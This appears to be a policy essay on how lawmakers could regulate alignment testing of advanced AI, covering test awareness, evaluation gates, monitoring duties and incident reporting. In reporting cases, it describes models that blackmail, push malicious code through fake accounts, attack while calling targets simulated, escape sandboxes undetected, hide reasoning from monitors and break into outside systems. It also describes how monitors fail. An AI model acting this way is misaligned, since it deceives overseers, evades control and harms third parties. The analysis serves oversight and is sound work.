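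Anthropic tested how test awareness affected an earlier model's behaviour. According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, misaligned behaviour increased moderately when Anthropic suppressed one of the model's internal signs of test awareness. Suppressing other signs had much smaller effects. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 in 2025 whether its blackmail scenario was real, the model's behaviour differed far more depending on its answer. The size of the effect seems to vary with the model and the test, so a regulator cannot apply a standard correction.

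Experts can also disagree about what the same results mean. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Newer models behaved better in later experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change. If they cannot agree on why the results improved, a court would struggle to decide whether a developer had met a standard based on those results.

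Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it. European regulators have since measured emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a language model can recognise a test without anyone programming it to, but examining records of its real use would be an equivalent remedy.

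Testers can also make tests more realistic. UK AISI built software that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often than they did in the open-source tool it was based on. The institute also used descriptions of its own staff's real coding tasks. This improves the evidence, but next year's models may recognize tests that this year's models don't.

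Test awareness also affects evidence of bad behaviour, since a developer may say that a model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Legislators could use that advice to narrow SB 53's exception for evaluations, which now gives developers a reason to classify an incident as part of a test.

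### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's requests to Congress in September included "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", in Stanciuc's summary. A gate would at least force a developer to run the tests and look at the results before a release. But a gate with a pass mark is an outcome standard, so it depends on measurements that are difficult to make. A gate before deployment would also come too late for some of the worst risks. Most of the agents on the message board used for the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Legislators could move the gate to the point where a developer first gives a model extensive access to the developer's own systems. SB 53 already asks large developers to describe how they review safeguards before such internal use.

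Dario Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is long enough to collect a good deal of evidence. If each trial lasted a full day, a developer running about 330 at a time could complete 30,000 in 90 days. Designing tests that the new model does not recognise as tests could take longer, and buying more computers would not speed that up.

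A waiting period also ends on a fixed date, whatever the evaluators find. It becomes a real limit on development only if someone can extend it, so its value depends on Amodei's separate proposal to let the government block risky training. If the government lacked that power, a company could receive an alarming result on day 80 and legally continue on day 91.

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, urged senators on 30 September to act before models learn to hide deception. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) bases the case for urgency partly on how quickly AI is improving. When asked to make the code for training a small model run faster, Claude achieved a threefold improvement in May 2025 and a 52-fold improvement in April 2026. Although this is evidence of rising capability rather than deception, it supports his argument because the tools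 for detecting deception may get worse while legislators wait for certainty.

His company, Apollo, also argues that outsiders can test models meaningfully only if they work inside the developer as embedded evaluators. Apollo does this kind of work and sells monitoring tools, so it stands to gain, but the evidence supports its argument. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not examine its earlier incidents. An embedded evaluator can read records of ordinary work, which avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests.

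Altman and Amodei agreed in September to give evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had this access, and that the company could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, including Apollo and METR, that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These terms are much better than six days of access, but they still depend on the companies' consent. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore wants a legal guarantee of access for auditors working with government examiners. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) asks whether oversight of such powerful systems should depend on voluntary promises at all. A law would also have to deal with a shortage of qualified people and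 evaluators who grow too close to the companies they work in.

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a limit that doesn't require measuring alignment. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The rest could go to customers and to safety research. An inspector can measure computing power more easily than deception. Classifying the research would be difficult, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable, and a company would have a strong incentive to label it as safety work. The cap would also slow harmless research along with dangerous research.

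The most restrictive idea is a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). With a ban, legislators don't have to decide how safe is safe enough, but they must define superintelligence well enough for a developer to know, before training a model, whether it would be illegal.

### Whether firm standards are premature

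Opponents of early rules argue that a legislature cannot write a good standard for something that scientists cannot yet measure. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws partly because national and international standards were still developing, and it feared a patchwork of rules. Peter Neumann warned the Senate in 1998 that bad standards can also last, using the Defense Department's Orange Book as his example.

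A pass mark for deception carries a risk that one for exhaust did not, because developers would have a reason to keep training a model until it passes, and that training can teach the model to hide its deception. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo gave this warning about their own method. A premature outcome standard for deception could leave the public worse off than no standard, because the models would be harder to catch and would be certified as safe.

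Supporters of stricter rules start from the same lack of knowledge. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the way models behave in evaluations "will soon provide almost no evidence" about their behaviour in novel situations. If he is right, no developer can show that a powerful model is safe, and supporters argue that a company should not proceed without that evidence. Similarly, a drug company has to prove its product before selling it, so a lack of good trials counts against the company. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter from dozens of organisations, argues that voluntary commitments have reached their limit and asks Congress to consider enforceable safeguards for how companies develop and test these systems.

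Medicine is an imperfect comparison because drug regulators and companies agree on how to run a trial, so a company knows what it has to do to get approval. A law that required proof of alignment would offer no such route, so it would amount to a ban until researchers developed a way to prove it. Some of the law's supporters would welcome a ban, but legislators should know that they would be voting for one.

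The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different rules in mind. The case against a pass mark for deception is strong, but it hardly applies to a duty to monitor agents or to stop a dangerous run, because neither requires agreement about what the model intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It starts from the same premise as the companies, that "Alignment is not solved", and gives this as the reason oversight matters more.

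Limits on development are the hardest case, and whether to impose them should depend on how severe the possible harm is. Holding back every chatbot until it stops inventing facts would do far more harm than good. A delay before a much stronger model starts building its successor is easier to justify, because the public would lose little by waiting and a mistake might be irreversible.

An outcome standard may also be workable for safeguards. To test a safeguard, a developer can instruct a model to try to escape or to deceive its monitor, and count how often the safeguard fails. Whether the model suspects a test matters less here, because it has been told to attack. If a monitor catches all 300 planted attempts, the 3/*n* rule puts its miss rate for attempts of that kind below 1%. A model could still refuse or deliberately hold back, so testers would need human attackers and several models.

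### What a law can require now

The simplest requirement is for developers to monitor every agent that can run code or reach another computer, and to report the share of runs they monitored. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered none of the ExploitGym runs, so reporting this share would have revealed the gap before July. To calculate the share, a developer needs a complete list of its runs, which is also useful to require.

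However, full coverage by a weak monitor would achieve little. UK AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reported that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

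Reading the model's reasoning would also help, but perhaps less each year. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. A law should therefore require developers to test their monitors with planted attempts at misbehavior, publish the share caught, and repeat the test for each new model.

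A duty to stop a run needs to specify what triggers a stop, who can order one, and what must happen before a restart. UK AISI's response to its own incident is a good model. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and committed to tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designed the tests. It made those changes before resuming most of its work around the end of September, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. A pause of several weeks would hurt a company more than a government institute, because the company has competitors. That is a reason to impose the duty on all companies by law.

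Such a duty would not depend on why the model misbehaved. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

Whether a company must report an incident should depend on what the agent did. SB 53 requires a report only when there is injury or evidence of a greater catastrophic risk, but legislators could require one whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission or falsifies its records, including during a test. In September 2026 Irwin, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into a German website in May and turned it into a message board. OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and had not disclosed it, and SB 53 may not have required them to.

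A reporting rule that covers many kinds of incidents would produce many reports, given that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A state could handle the volume by accepting short notices for minor cases and requiring full accounts only for serious ones. It could also promise not to treat a report filed promptly as proof of fault, so that companies have less reason to avoid looking for incidents. Carson would add a duty to preserve the logs, without which an investigator cannot check the reports.

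Outside access makes the other duties easier to verify, and it can improve a company's own work. When Anthropic gathered transcripts to share with METR, it found some that its earlier search had missed, which led it to discover the fourth of Claude's break-ins.
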